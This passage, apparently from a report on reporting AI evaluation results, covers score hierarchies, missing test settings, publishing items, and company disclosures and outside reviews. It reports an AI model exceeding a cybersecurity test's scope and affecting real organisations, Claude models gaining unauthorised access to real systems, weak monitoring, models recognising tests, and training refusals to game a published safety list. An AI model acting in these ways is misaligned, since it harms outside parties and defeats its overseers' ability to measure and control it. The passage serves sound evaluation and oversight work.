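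A second project from 2026 organises published scores. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, place each score in a five-level hierarchy:

1. **Family:** a group of related benchmarks, such as those based on MATH.
2. **Composite:** an index that combines several benchmarks, if there is one.
3. **Benchmark:** a single test with its own data and scoring method.
4. **Split:** a part of the benchmark, such as algebra or one programming language.
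5. **Metric:** the scoring rule, such as accuracy.

For example, a reader who sees that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" can trace that number to its accuracy on one split of MATH-500, as published by Artificial Analysis. The split is the level closest to a regime, but the benchmark's designers choose the splits, so finding a failure that cuts across them still requires item-level data.

The same project shows how little information usually accompanies a score. Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of them. If different organisations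 tested two regimes, a difference between the scores could therefore come from the test settings.

#### Privacy, leaked questions and misuse

The most common objection to publishing test items is that they will end up in training data, and later models will score well because they have seen the questions. OpenEval replies that developers can also use a public list to filter those questions out, and that outsiders can check for suspicious results. It suggests keeping some items secret, restricting access to verified researchers, or delaying publication.

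These safeguards help, but filtering depends on developers who benefit from not doing it. The problem may be worse for safety tests than for tests of ability. A developer could train a model to refuse the exact requests on a published list of failures, which would raise its refusal rate without fixing its behavior in the rest of the regime. Testing the model on secret requests from the same regime would reveal this, so a safety test needs some requests that are never published.

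Item-level results on harmful requests could also be misused. The model's harmful answers may contain dangerous information, and attackers could learn from the prompts that worked. For each request, a developer could instead publish an anonymous identifier, the broad category, the number of samples and the number of failures. Readers could then see whether a few requests account for most of the failures, but they couldn't check the judge or regroup the requests by wording. Verified researchers would need the full text to do either.

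Privacy is hardest to protect in rare regimes, because an unusual conversation may identify the person who had it even without a name. Reports usually suppress results for very small groups as a precaution, but this removes the groups most likely to contain concentrated error. A report can instead combine these groups into one row and give its total count and failure rate. Burnell and colleagues accept that privacy or practical constraints sometimes prevent the release of item-level results, but they think release should usually be possible and point out that medicine and psychology have made progress with sensitive data.

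Preparing the data is more manageable, since the answers already exist once a test has run, though someone still has to convert, check and upload them. Burnell and colleagues add that researchers have had few incentives to do this work, and that many fear others will find flaws in their systems or publish first.

### What companies disclose

AI companies publish some of these items. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results separately for single requests and long conversations, and with and without the instructions used on its chat site. It also gives a margin of error of 14 points for the long conversations about suicide and self-harm. If that is a 95% interval, it implies a sample of only about 50 conversations, which is small for such an important figure. OpenAI's study of deployment simulation reports the predicted and observed rates for all 20 categories of misbehaviour,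 so readers can see that a few categories caused most of the error.

Companies have also reported denominators for some rare failures. During a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and that the safeguards used in general releases were off. The rate was 21%, with a plausible range of roughly 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. It describes this test and not ordinary use, so it belongs in its own row.

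A second set of incidents shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic found three of them after scanning about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests where it thought the model could have reached the internet, a rate of about two per 100,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents it already knew about, a rate of less than one per 100 million.

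The larger search included many transcripts from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, so its lower figure doesn't mean that the models were safer than the first scan suggested. All four incidents happened in tests built by one partner, where a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet although its instructions described a simulation without access. The most informative denominator would be the number of runs with that misconfiguration. Even a careful count by regime can miss some of the relevant runs, as the first scan missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident because the search had not identified them as having internet access.

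Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses catastrophic risk, includes the equivalent of a list of untested regimes. It has separate sections on limitations and on matters outside its scope. The limitations include the possibilities that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale, that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some misalignment appears only in particular contexts and is hard to find. Each of these could make past failure rates a poor guide to future ones.

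Outside reviewers can test whether such a report supports its conclusion. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed one part of Anthropic's report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. If that is the main reason, the conclusion may not hold for a more capable model.

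The review also shows the value of individual cases. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their evidence was limited to the company's internal report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. They also gave Anthropic the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

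METR had much more access for a later review of another part of the report, including extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The two reviews covered different risks, so comparing them doesn't show how much the extra access changed METR's judgement. Under the later agreement, Anthropic could redact private information, but METR could disclose whether its findings depended on anything redacted, so readers can at least know when important evidence is missing.

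### A model table

The opening example, in which an update halves an assistant's ordinary failure rate but makes the assistant worse in the rare regime, can serve as a reporting template. Suppose the developer tests each version on 50,000 ordinary requests and 2,500 rare ones, and assigns a harm score of 1 to a minor failure and 100 to a serious one. Arrows show the change from the old version to the new one, and brackets give 95% intervals.

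| | Ordinary traffic | Rare regime | All traffic (weighted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| Failures in the test | 50 → 25 | 750 → 850 | |
| Failure rate, old version | 0.10% (0.07–0.13%) | 30% (28–32%) | 0.40% |
| Failure rate, new version | 0.05% (0.03–0.07%) | 34% (32–36%) | 0.39% |
| Error share | 25% → 13% | 75% → 87% | 100% |
| Serious failures in the test | 0 → 0 (rate below 0.006%) | 10 → 20 | |
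| CVaR of harm (worst 5%) | 0.02 → 0.01 | 8.9 → 16.8 | 0.16 → 0.24 |
| Not tested | Long conversations, images | Long conversations, images | |

An accompanying file would give the regime, severity and result for each request, with the text removed where necessary.

The last column weights each regime by its share of traffic. Pooling the tests without these weights would give failure rates of 1.5% and 1.7%, because the developer deliberately oversampled rare requests. With these test sizes, the failure rate clearly changed in both regimes, but the two overall rates are too close to tell apart. Average harm rose even though the overall failure rate fell slightly, because serious failures doubled in the rare regime. That doubling is less certain than the rise in the rare regime's failure rate, since a gap as large as 10 versus 20 serious failures would appear by chance about one time in ten.

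Testing takes much of the work. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 30% to 34%, the developer needs about 2,100 rare requests per version. Collecting that many by random sampling would take about 210,000 requests, so looking for rare ones directly is much less work. Detecting the fall in ordinary failures takes about 47,000 ordinary requests per version.

Even tests of this size can't rule out serious failures on ordinary requests. The new version had none in testing, but the upper bound of 0.006% still allows about 59 per million requests overall. The rare regime produces an estimated 80 per million, so ordinary traffic could be causing almost three-quarters as many serious failures as the rare regime.
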